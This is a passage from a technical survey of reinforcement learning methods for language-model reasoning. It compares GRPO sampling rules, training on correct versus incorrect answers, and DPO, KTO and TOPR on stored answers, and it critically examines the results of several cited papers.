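Developers can also adjust the group size to each problem instead of selecting problems that suit a fixed size. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a problem that the model first solves on its tenth try. A fixed group of eight misses that success, while an easier problem, solved on the second try, gets more samples than it needs. *GDEPO* (2026) keeps sampling the same problem until it gets a correct answer or reaches a limit. At a success rate of p, the first correct answer takes 1/p tries on average, or 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%, so the limit determines which problems the method can make usable for training.

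Using larger groups for every problem is a less targeted remedy. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that increasing the group size for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters reduced the rate of zero-advantage groups by 17%. About 5% of groups still had zero advantage after this and other measures.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, kept the total number of answers fixed and redistributed them. GRPO in their experiments generates 16 answers per problem. Their method first generates eight and then treats the problem according to the result:

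- If all eight are wrong, it generates two more at a time until one is right or the shared budget runs out. A rescued problem enters the update as one correct and one incorrect answer.
- If some but fewer than half are right, it keeps the correct answers and an equal number of incorrect ones.
- If at least half are right but not all, it keeps all eight.
- If a group remains all right or all wrong, it keeps about four answers and replaces the group's success rate with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1, so the advantages aren't zero.

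The first rule also changes how much each problem counts. A group with one correct and one incorrect answer gets the same total weight as any other evenly split group, even if the correct answer took twenty tries. The last rule is harder to justify because it produces an update without any contrast between right and wrong answers.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method averaged 34.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 34.0% for GRPO and 34.1% for DAPO. On the 7B model, it averaged 48.0%, against 46.9% for GRPO and 47.5% for DAPO. Of these gains, only the 7B gain over GRPO came close to statistical significance (p = 0.05). On programming problems, a 7B model scored 26.4%, against 23.8% for GRPO and 25.2% for DAPO, and both differences were significant.

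The savings in computing were clearer. Total computation per step fell by about 48%, and a step with the 1.5B model took 19.1 minutes instead of 34.3. The savings came from the update stage, which used an average of 4.6 answers per problem instead of 16. All the methods had the same budget for generating answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried halving GRPO's group size. This used about the same computation per step as their method but scored only 32.1%, so the choice of answers mattered as well as the number.

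### A correlation of −0.86

Zhang and colleagues support their focus on never-solved problems with a correlation. For checkpoints from two variants of GRPO, one stronger than the other, they measured the share of problems in the batch for which every sampled answer was wrong. They also measured relative performance, which is the variant's test score divided by the higher of the two variants' scores at that step. Across all the checkpoints, the two measures had a correlation of −0.86.

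This doesn't show that never-solved problems make training worse. A weaker model leaves more problems unsolved and also does worse on tests, so the two numbers would be correlated even if all-wrong groups did no harm. Dividing by the better score removes the general improvement over time but not the difference between the variants, so a variant that is better for any reason will tend to have both a higher relative score and fewer unsolved problems. Successive checkpoints from one run are also very similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

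A causal test would change only the number of all-wrong groups. The main experiment comes closer to this than the correlation does, though it changed several things at once. On the 1.5B model, the new method reduced the share of never-solved problems from 33.6% to 26.1%, and accuracy rose by half a point, which could be chance.

### Do filters remove the problems with most to teach?

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, because groups of samples for hard problems rarely contain a correct answer. The model therefore gets little practice on problems at the limit of its abilities. *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder problems more samples instead.

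The bias against hard problems comes from the fixed group size, not from discarding groups. Plain GRPO gives all-wrong groups zero weight, so hard problems make up the same share of its mixed groups as they do under dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling adds more mixed groups but keeps the proportions the same. Using larger groups for hard problems is therefore a sensible remedy.

Difficulty bands also discard groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. With 16 answers, a 30–70% band rejects every group with one to four correct answers, including the rare successes on hard problems. A developer can discard unanimous groups without losing any signal from the reward, but a narrow band or a permanent filter removes useful training data.

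Bae and colleagues give a mathematical argument for choosing problems in a band around a 50% success rate. For a given problem, they measure how far the starting model is from the best model that training could reach under a KL penalty of strength β. They state that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the success rate, and this expression is largest at p = 50%. But the formula is an approximation for strong penalties, not a true minimum. At p = 50%, the exact distance is log cosh(1/(2β)), which is always smaller than the formula gives. With weaker penalties, the distance also peaks at harder problems, and at β = 0.1 the peak is near p = 10%. By this measure, hard problems can be the most useful for training. The advantage of problems near 50% is that a small group of answers usually includes both correct and incorrect ones.

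Another response is to keep dynamic sampling but give hard problems more weight. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that among the groups that survive dynamic sampling, the average advantage is multiplied by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) for a correct answer and by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)) for an incorrect one. With a success rate p of 10% and a group size G of eight, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92. They conclude that dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid its mistakes on hard problems more than to build on its rare successes.

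The formulas are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The average for incorrect answers rises only because the zeros from all-wrong groups no longer count towards it. Within each remaining group, the advantages are unchanged, and the upward and downward pushes still balance.

The proposed remedy doubles the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half are correct. Because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all of a model's answers, this multiplies the expected update from a problem with success rate p by roughly 2 − p, which gives hard problems between 1.5 and 2 times their usual weight.

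Gan and colleagues tested this by training two pretrained models for 200 steps with groups of 16. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| DAPO | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| DAPO, correct answers on hard problems × 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| DAPO, correct answers on hard problems × 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| DAPO, correct answers on hard problems × 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

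The gains of about five points over DAPO are large and required no change to the sampling rule. The share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 32 tries, depending on the benchmark, also rose by about six points on both models. However, the best multiplier was chosen on the same seven benchmarks used for the final scores, and one of them, AIME 2024, was also the validation set during training. Both choices could inflate the advantage, although every multiplier tested beat DAPO.

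The drop at 2.5 was larger for the 4B model. Gan and colleagues suggest that smaller models find fewer correct answers to hard problems and so are more sensitive to excessive weight on each one. If a model finds no correct answers, there are none to weight more heavily, and developers have to change the task or the reward, for example by adding hints or giving partial credit.

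## What do correct and incorrect samples each teach?

GRPO raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones in the same update, so its results don't show how much the model learns from each. Several research groups have separated the two effects by discarding the incorrect answers before the update (correct-only training) or discarding the correct ones (incorrect-only training). Incorrect-only training has matched GRPO on some tasks, even though a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one, but on others it has taught the model nothing. The base model's success rate explains much of this difference.

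### Where the probability goes

A language model computes a number called a logit for each option, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives how one update changes the logits. When the model samples an option that had probability π, rewarding it has two effects, up to a common factor: it raises that option's logit by 1 − π and lowers each other option's logit by that other option's probability. Penalising the sampled option reverses these changes, so the other logits rise in proportion to their options' current probabilities.

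The derivation is for single tokens, but the same arithmetic works for a model choosing among four complete answers. With a step size of 1, a single update has these effects:

| Answer | Before | After penalising A | After penalising C | After rewarding B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 32.4% | 61.2% | 28.0% |
| B | 30% | 43.3% | 30.1% | 55.7% |
| C | 15% | 18.6% | 4.8% | 11.9% |
| D | 5% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

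Suppose B, the model's second choice, is correct. Penalising A raises B's probability from 30% to 43.3%, even though the model never sampled B. Rewarding B instead raises it to 55.7% and lowers the probability of all three other answers.

Suppose that B is wrong and D is correct. Penalising A adds 13 points to B and less than one point to D. If the model then samples B and is penalised, most of the probability returns to A, which rises to 45.9%, while D reaches only 6.1%. Penalising C at the start would even lower D, because A gains so much. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, call this the squeeze effect, in which penalising anything other than the model's top choice raises the top choice the most. By contrast, a single reward for D would raise it from 5% to 16.5%. Learning from failure therefore works well when the model's next-best alternatives are correct,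 which is often the case for a good starting model.

### The same average update, with different noise

Training only on correct samples has the same goal as training only on incorrect ones, because maximising the success rate p is the same as minimising the failure rate 1 − p. If correct answers earn +1 in the first kind of training and incorrect answers earn −1 in the second, the average updates are also identical, at least for the first update after sampling.

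When D is the correct answer, correct-only and incorrect-only training both raise its logit by an average of 0.0475 per sample. Correct-only training raises it by 0.95 on the 5% of samples that contain D, while incorrect-only training raises it by 0.05 on each of the other 95%. The incorrect-only updates also each move A's logit up or down by 0.5, and these movements almost cancel out. In a batch of limited size, this noise can easily outweigh the small gain for D. At high success rates the situation reverses, and correct-only training makes most of the updates.

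With GRPO's advantages, the averages also differ. The total upward and downward weights in a group are equal, but at a success rate of p, correct answers supply a share 1 − p of the average update and incorrect answers supply the remaining p. When p is 5%, discarding the incorrect answers removes 5% of the average update, and discarding the correct ones removes 95%.

Without a reward baseline, correct-only training also keeps rewarding answers to problems that the model always solves. These updates average to zero, but each one favours the solutions that were sampled. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows that an update can raise the total probability of correct answers while lowering the probability of correct answers the model didn't sample. Over many passes, the model can settle on a few solutions per problem. Incorrect-only training makes no updates on a problem once the model stops failing it.

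### Training on one kind of sample

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampling eight answers per problem. They compared GRPO and PPO with runs that learned only from correct answers, with a raw reward of +1, or only from incorrect ones, with a raw reward of −1. For testing, they sampled 256 answers per problem.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
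|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Correct only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Incorrect only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

Incorrect-only training came within about a point of GRPO on a single try (pass@1) on all three benchmarks, without rewarding any correct answers. Correct-only training did about as well on a single try, but it fell below the base model starting at four tries on MATH, eight on AMC23 (another set of competition problems) and sixteen on AIME.

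There is stronger evidence that incorrect-only training preserves success over many tries than that it increases it. At 256 tries, it matched the untrained model on MATH and AMC23, and its lead on AIME was only two of the thirty problems. Under correct-only training, success on MATH fell from 96.9% to 91.2%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly under correct-only training and stayed near its starting level under incorrect-only training. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and tracked the probability of the top-ranked token. Incorrect-only training slowed the concentration of probability on that token but didn't stop it, as the squeeze effect predicts.

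The other model in the original experiment, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode that produces long reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in its non-thinking mode. Incorrect-only training raised its MATH pass@1 to 94.0%, close to GRPO's 93.9% and to the 94.5% it had reached in thinking mode before this training. Correct-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. This is a favourable test for learning from failure because the model could already solve these problems.

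Incorrect-only training also deteriorated after hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the correct answers but giving them a tenth of the weight. With this weighting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256 on MATH, and training did not deteriorate in longer runs.

### When the model starts out weak

In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues suspected that results like these depend on how well the model already handles the task, which they call model–task alignment and measure with pass@k before training. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned one, on three mathematics and eight logic benchmarks. They classified Qwen as strong on mathematics, and both models as strong on the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a logic benchmark. They classified all other combinations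 of model and task as weak.

For each model, they ran DAPO three times in each subject, mathematics and logic: once with all samples, once with only the correct ones and once with only the incorrect ones. Each run lasted 300 steps. The mathematics runs used one set of problems, and the logic runs used puzzles from SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of computer-generated puzzle.

| Model and benchmark | Before | All samples | Correct only | Incorrect only |
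|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0% | 46.4% | 31.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 67.2% |

On SynLogic, where both models almost always failed at first, incorrect-only training taught them nothing, while correct-only training raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 24.8%. The arithmetic above predicts this, because at a success rate of 1.5%, incorrect answers supply about 1.5% of the average update under group-normalised advantages. Incorrect-only training kept entropy high on the logic puzzles, but accuracy stayed low, so varied answers are of little use if almost none are right.

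Wu and colleagues class Llama as weak in mathematics, yet training it only on incorrect samples gave slightly better MATH500 results than training it only on correct ones. Llama's starting success rate on MATH500 was 32.5%, much closer to Qwen's 40.8% than to the roughly 1% that both models scored on SynLogic. The success rate therefore predicts the outcome better than the strong and weak categories do.

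The eight logic benchmarks are also less independent than they look, because each model's logic results all come from one set of SynLogic training runs. Llama started at 38.6% on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, but incorrect-only training lowered this to 34.2%. The update depends on the success rate on the training problems, which was close to zero.

Wu and colleagues found the same dependence for other training shortcuts:

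- **Random rewards** raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 57.5% but lowered Llama's from 32.5% to 26.8%.
- **Training on a single problem** took Qwen to 65.2% on MATH500. Single puzzles gave almost no improvement on SynLogic as a whole.
- **Majority-vote rewards**, which treat the model's most frequent answer as correct, raised Qwen's MATH500 score to 62.1% when the model trained on the test questions themselves. On SynLogic, the same method raised its score only from 1.5% to 1.8%.

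Qwen may have seen the mathematics benchmarks in pretraining, but that can't fully explain why random rewards raised its scores. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 question, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 40.2% of the time. Neither model could complete any of the KOR-Bench Operation questions this way, yet random rewards still raised Qwen's score on them from 27.2% to 53.6%.

The single-problem runs also show the effect of the success rate. Before training, Qwen solved one puzzle in one of sixteen tries and another in five of sixteen. Its success rate on both rose within a few dozen steps, and the improvement spread to other puzzles of the same type but not to other types. On a puzzle that it had never solved in sixteen tries, its success rate was still zero after 300 steps.

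### Diversity, answer length and generalisation

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the same three-way comparison on three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models, using the DAPO mathematics problems. Their models had quite different histories, and so did their results:

| Starting model | Correct only | Incorrect only | Both |
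|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained with much mathematics | Improves | Improves | Improves most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model | Learns to guess answers without reasoning | Fluctuates and produces garbled text | Improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained on a stronger model's reasoning | Gets worse | Gets worse | Improves |

Qwen3-8B-Base failed under both correct-only and incorrect-only training. Under correct-only training, its answers became shorter until it wrote only a final result, which can still earn the reward when the guess is right. Under incorrect-only training, each penalty moved probability to other tokens, and after enough penalties some of it reached tokens that made no sense in context.

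On the distilled model, correct-only training reduced entropy and shortened the answers, while incorrect-only training kept entropy high and lengthened them. Incorrect-only training also led to lower reward on the training problems but better scores on the validation problems. Tang and colleagues conclude that incorrect samples help the model generalise.

They also counted short sequences of tokens in the models' answers. Correct-only training produced the largest share of sequences that had already appeared in correct answers, and incorrect-only training produced the largest share that had never appeared before. They interpret the new sequences as newly discovered reasoning paths. But garbled text also contains many new sequences, so a high count doesn't show that the model has found a useful idea.

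In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also found that models generalised better from incorrect samples. They trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics and tested them on four other benchmarks, including science questions. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 46.1% after incorrect-only training, 44.9% after training on both kinds and 44.1% after correct-only training. Incorrect-only training was also the most robust to irrelevant text in the prompts. Accuracy fell less after correct-only training when answers had to fit the length limit used in training, so those models had adapted more closely to the training conditions.

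### Why wrong answers can dominate

*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving more emphasis to correct samples, even if incorrect ones preserve variety. The paper studies training on stale samples, which were generated by an earlier version of the model. This kind of training is efficient but tends to become unstable. In the paper's GRPO runs, correct answers supplied a minority of both the tokens and the total push on the model.

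Tokens from incorrect answers can dominate training for two reasons. Models write longer answers to hard problems, which they often get wrong, so incorrect answers contain more tokens. Models also fail more often early in training, so there are more incorrect answers. When these tokens dominate, training can suppress useful steps in wrong answers. Penalties on very unlikely tokens can also produce extremely large updates.

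Length is the more convincing reason, because group-relative advantages already compensate for the number of failures. The upward push on correct answers balances the downward push on wrong ones if the loss weights each answer equally. If it weights each token equally and the wrong answers are twice as long, the downward push is twice as large as the upward one.

BAPO restores the balance by adjusting the clipping limits at each update. It includes more low-probability tokens from correct answers and excludes more from incorrect ones, until correct answers contribute at least 40% of the training signal or the limits reach their bounds. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO scored 70.8% on AIME 2024 and 62.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 69.2% and 59.2% with GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were 2.5 and 1.2 points.

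### More weight for correct answers, or less?

| Source | Recommendation | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Give correct answers a tenth of the weight | Qwen models on MATH, raw rewards |
| Tang and colleagues | Give correct answers half the weight | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, normalised advantages |
| Mu and colleagues | Train on incorrect answers first, then on both | Distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model |
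| Wu and colleagues | Rely on incorrect answers alone only where the model is already strong | Qwen and Llama, mathematics and logic |
| Xi and colleagues | Raise the share of correct answers to at least 40% | Stale samples |

Some of these recommendations conflict less than they seem to. With raw rewards, changing the weight of correct answers from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as changing the baseline and the step size, so the average update keeps its direction. With normalised advantages, halving the weight of correct answers multiplies the average update from a problem by (1 + p)/2, which gives hard problems about half their usual influence. Gan and colleagues improved on DAPO by giving correct answers more weight on hard problems.

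Peng and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Xi and colleagues also agree that a sample's effect depends on which of its tokens the update changes. Penalising a likely token spreads probability out, as penalising A did in the example, while penalising an unlikely one concentrates it, as penalising C did. The pattern reverses for correct answers, where rewarding unlikely tokens preserves variety. Tang and colleagues gave extra weight to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in correct ones, then gradually reduced that weight during training. This beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points on all three models, averaged over five benchmarks, although they used the same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint.

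The starting model accounts for part of the remaining disagreement, including why incorrect-only training worked for Qwen on mathematics and failed on SynLogic. But it can't explain why results differ for the same model. Tang and colleagues found that incorrect-only training damaged DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, while Mu and colleagues found almost no change on AIME 2024 (55.3% before and 54.9% after) and a rise from 59.8% to 64.7% on the four other benchmarks.

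Their training problems and length limits differed, and Mu and colleagues stopped training when performance levelled off, while the other runs lasted 300 steps. The treatment of groups in which every answer was wrong may matter too. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's advantages before removing the correct answers, so these groups had no effect. Tang and colleagues describe an objective that penalises every wrong answer, including answers to problems the model never solves. On those problems, the penalties only move probability from one wrong answer to another.

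In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this matters. They study tasks where failing a check proves an answer wrong but passing doesn't prove it right, such as programming problems with only a few public tests. Their method penalises failures in proportion to the share of the group that passed, so an all-wrong group gets no weight. It also weakens the penalty once an answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. In their tests on programming problems, it beat two incorrect-only methods that lacked the group weighting.

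With Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the method raised pass@1 only slightly, from 25.0% to 26.9%, but raised pass@512 from 51.1% to 67.0%. GRPO raised pass@1 to 37.2% but lowered pass@512 to 48.5%. Before training, about a fifth of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, so GRPO was rewarding some incorrect programs, which may have contributed to the drop in pass@512.

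## What does the imbalance do to preference training, offline and online?

DPO learns from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem, so its data come only from problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Suppose a developer samples eight answers to each of 1,000 problems, and the model has the same success rate on all of them:

| | p = 2% | p = 50% | p = 98% |
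|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, for rejection fine-tuning | 160 | 4,000 | 7,840 |
| Problems with both correct and incorrect answers | 149 | 992 | 149 |
| DPO pairs, one per mixed problem | 149 | 992 | 149 |
| DPO pairs, all combinations | 1,098 | 14,000 | 1,098 |

Rejection fine-tuning gets more data as the success rate rises, although at 98% almost all of it comes from problems the model no longer needs to practice. The number of possible preference pairs peaks at middling success rates and is equally low at 2% and 98%. At 2%, forming every possible pair means using each of the 160 correct answers about seven times, so the model sees the same few solutions paired with many different mistakes. At 98%, the 160 wrong answers are the ones reused, each paired with several different solutions.

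DPO can lose a lot of data even on real problem sets, which mix easy and hard problems. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and had to skip about half the problems in each batch because the sampled answers to each were all correct or all incorrect.

### The DPO loss

The loss on a pair is −log σ(β(Δ_correct − Δ_incorrect)), where each Δ is log(π/π_ref), the log ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the frozen reference copy. At the start both log ratios are zero, so σ is 0.5 and every pair has a loss of 0.693.

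Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) go through the derivation of the DPO loss in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. If training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant shared by every answer to the problem. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, takes the probability of preferring one answer to another as σ of the difference in their rewards. The constant cancels in that difference, which leaves the DPO loss.

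If a verifier gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the best model under this derivation has log ratios that differ by exactly 1/β, and the modelled preference for the correct answer is σ(1), or 73%. But the verifier always ranks the correct answer higher, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past 1/β. The reference model therefore restrains DPO less than the derivation suggests, and long training on a few pairs can move the model a long way.

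The success rate affects how often a problem yields a pair, but not how much each pair counts at first. With one random pair per mixed problem, the average first update is proportional to the chance of a mixed group times the difference between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers. This update has the same direction as GRPO's. With eight samples per problem, a problem with a 2% success rate gets 15% of the weight of one at 50%, compared with 11% under GRPO and 8% under Dr. GRPO. Averaging the loss over every possible pair reduces noise but leaves these proportions unchanged. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this and saw no substantial change in performance.

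Hu and colleagues also prove that DPO and a broad family of related losses can't improve a model where it is weak and also preserve it where it is already ideal. These losses push the model away from the reference on every pair, even where the reference needs no change. This result matters less for checkable problems because the theorem assumes that a particular mix of answers is ideal, whereas with a 0/1 reward any mix of correct answers is equally good.

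Results from a strong starting model are consistent with this. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the model scored 94.0% on GSM8K before training. Imitation lowered the score to 87.6% and offline GRPO to 87.3%, while DPO left it at 94.2% and online GRPO at 93.7%. But DPO used about a fortieth as many training examples and a tenth of the learning rate, so it may have preserved the score simply by changing the model less.

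### When the preferred answer becomes less likely too

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose a correct answer starts at 2% and an incorrect one at 20%, and training lowers both to 1%. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, even though the correct answer is now half as likely. The 20 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to other answers.

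*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. In its simplest experiments, which used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-word answers, the preferred word could still lose a lot of probability. When the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, the words that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both preferred and rejected answers became much less likely after DPO, on both training and test data.

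Displacement occurs because all answers depend on the same parameters. A correct and an incorrect solution to an equation may use nearly the same steps in slightly different words, so making the incorrect one less likely can also make the correct one less likely. If a model could adjust each complete answer's logit separately, a training step on one pair would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred answer would always become more likely.

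Displacement isn't always harmful, because on a checkable problem only the total probability of all correct answers matters. At a success rate of 50%, the lost probability may well go to another correct answer. At 2%, if the lost probability spreads in proportion to what the model already favours, about 98% of it goes to wrong answers, and the success rate can fall even as the loss improves. Displacement should be most harmful where correct answers were already rare, though this is a prediction from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

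When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely, a common remedy is to add an ordinary imitation term for that answer. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from this in DPO runs that regularly drew new samples. They explain that the preferred answers had not become much less likely in those runs. Their model started with a 34% success rate on held-out problems from the same collection, so the result doesn't show what happens when the starting rate is 2%.

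### Learning from unpaired answers

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let r be the log ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference, and let z₀ be a reference point that estimates how far the model has drifted overall. As *SLIME* (2026) sets it out, the loss is

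- λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) for a good answer
- λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a bad answer.

KTO's loss falls when good answers rise above the reference point and bad answers drop below it. The constant λ_D weights the good answers, and λ_U weights the bad ones. At p = 2% in the example above, KTO could use all 8,000 answers, and a λ_D 49 times as large as λ_U would give the 160 correct answers the same total weight as the 7,840 incorrect ones.

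About 6,800 of those incorrect answers come from problems with no correct answer in the sample, so they don't show what a correct one would look like. The class weights can't make up for this. As with raw rewards in online training, they don't change the direction of the average first update. They affect the direction of later updates only once the model has moved away from the one that wrote the answers.

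*KTO* (2024) tested imbalance by randomly discarding up to 90% of the good answers in a preference data set. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, a KTO-trained Llama model with 7 billion parameters still matched or beat its DPO-trained counterpart. This shows that KTO tolerates unequal numbers of good and bad answers, but we can't conclude that it works for a weak model, because discarding answers at random doesn't make the task harder.

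### How much should incorrect answers count in a fixed data set?

REINFORCE also needs no pairs, but it can fail badly on stored answers. When a model trains on its own samples, an incorrect answer that has become unlikely rarely appears again, so the penalties on it stop. A fixed data set keeps supplying such answers. Each penalty lowers their log-probability further, with no lower limit, and the model eventually starts to write nonsense.

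Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, propose TOPR, a method that prevents this. Correct answers always get full weight, as in imitation. An incorrect answer's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, capped at 1. If an incorrect answer had a probability of 10% when sampled and now has 1%, its penalty shrinks to a tenth.

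The TOPR experiments trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with 16 stored answers per problem, a reward of +1 or −1 and no drift penalty. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were invalid. PPO soon stopped improving because its clipping rule blocked most updates. DPO, with up to 16 pairs per problem, did better but fell well short of TOPR. Training on the correct answers alone was stable but also did clearly worse than TOPR. After TOPR training, fewer test questions had only a few correct answers or none.

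Le Roux and colleagues then varied the balance between correct and incorrect answers. They selected two sets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% correct and one with 50%, and changed the baseline c that they subtracted from the rewards. A correct answer then has a weight of 1 − c and an incorrect one 1 + c. If a share s of the answers is correct, the effective share is

s(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2s)c).

On both sets, accuracy peaked when the effective share was around 10% to 20%, and it fell markedly above 50%. To reach 15%, each correct answer needs 1.6 times the weight of an incorrect one in the first set, but only 0.18 times in the second. By the same formula, a data set with 2% correct answers would need a ratio of nearly nine to one. So this result supports giving each correct answer more weight when correct answers are very rare, rather than favouring incorrect answers in every data set.

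When the share of correct answers is too low, the model lowers the probability of most of its training answers, including the correct ones. This damage is similar to likelihood displacement. TOPR recovered because it keeps correct answers at full weight however unlikely they become. A variant that also reduced the weight of unlikely correct answers did not recover.

Both sets came from the same model, so the experiment varied the balance of the data, not the strength of the model. Another experiment gives a hint about strength. Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the batch with incorrect ones. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% under uniform sampling. The method helped less in early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where, as they put it, every positive example counts because the model's success rate was low.

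#### An older result that favoured correct answers

One experiment seems to conflict with the 10% to 20% peak. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B to imitate both correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions, each labeled good or bad. At test time they gave the model the good label and asked for a solution.

| Correct to incorrect answers | GSM8K accuracy |
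|---|---|
| Before this training | 17% |
| 100 to 1 | 18% |
| 10 to 1 | 18% |
| 1 to 1 | 15% |

These differences are small. With 1,319 test questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so only the drop at one to one might be more than chance. The method teaches the model to write incorrect answers after the bad label, without making them less likely in general, so it works only if the model learns what the labels mean. In a related experiment with labels on individual steps, the model often wrote valid steps after a bad label. Havrilla and colleagues suspected that a larger model or an easier task would give better results.

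The 2024 result mainly shows that a weak model gained little from labelled failures. The TOPR experiments a year later used a stronger model and a loss that directly penalises incorrect answers, so they are better evidence on how to balance such a loss.

#### Why the baseline matters for stored answers

The choice of baseline changes the average update when training on stored answers, but not when training on fresh samples. Le Roux and colleagues prove that, with stored answers, lowering the baseline in plain REINFORCE pulls the trained model towards the model that generated the data, and raising it pushes the trained model away. Lowering the baseline to −1 removes the incorrect answers from training.

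AsymRE, another REINFORCE variant, uses this effect deliberately by setting the baseline below the group's mean reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both show that lowering the baseline adds some imitation of all the stored answers, right and wrong. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares the two methods on samples from older versions of the model and reports an average of 48.4% for AsymRE and 46.4% for GRPO. AsymRE scored higher than GRPO on four benchmarks, including by nine points on MATH500, but lower on AMC23 and both years of AIME.

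AsymRE thus gives more weight to correct answers, while TOPR works best when incorrect ones dominate. A likely reason is that TOPR already reduces the penalty on incorrect answers that have become unlikely. AsymRE has no such rule and stays stable by giving all incorrect answers less weight.

### Why stored pairs go stale

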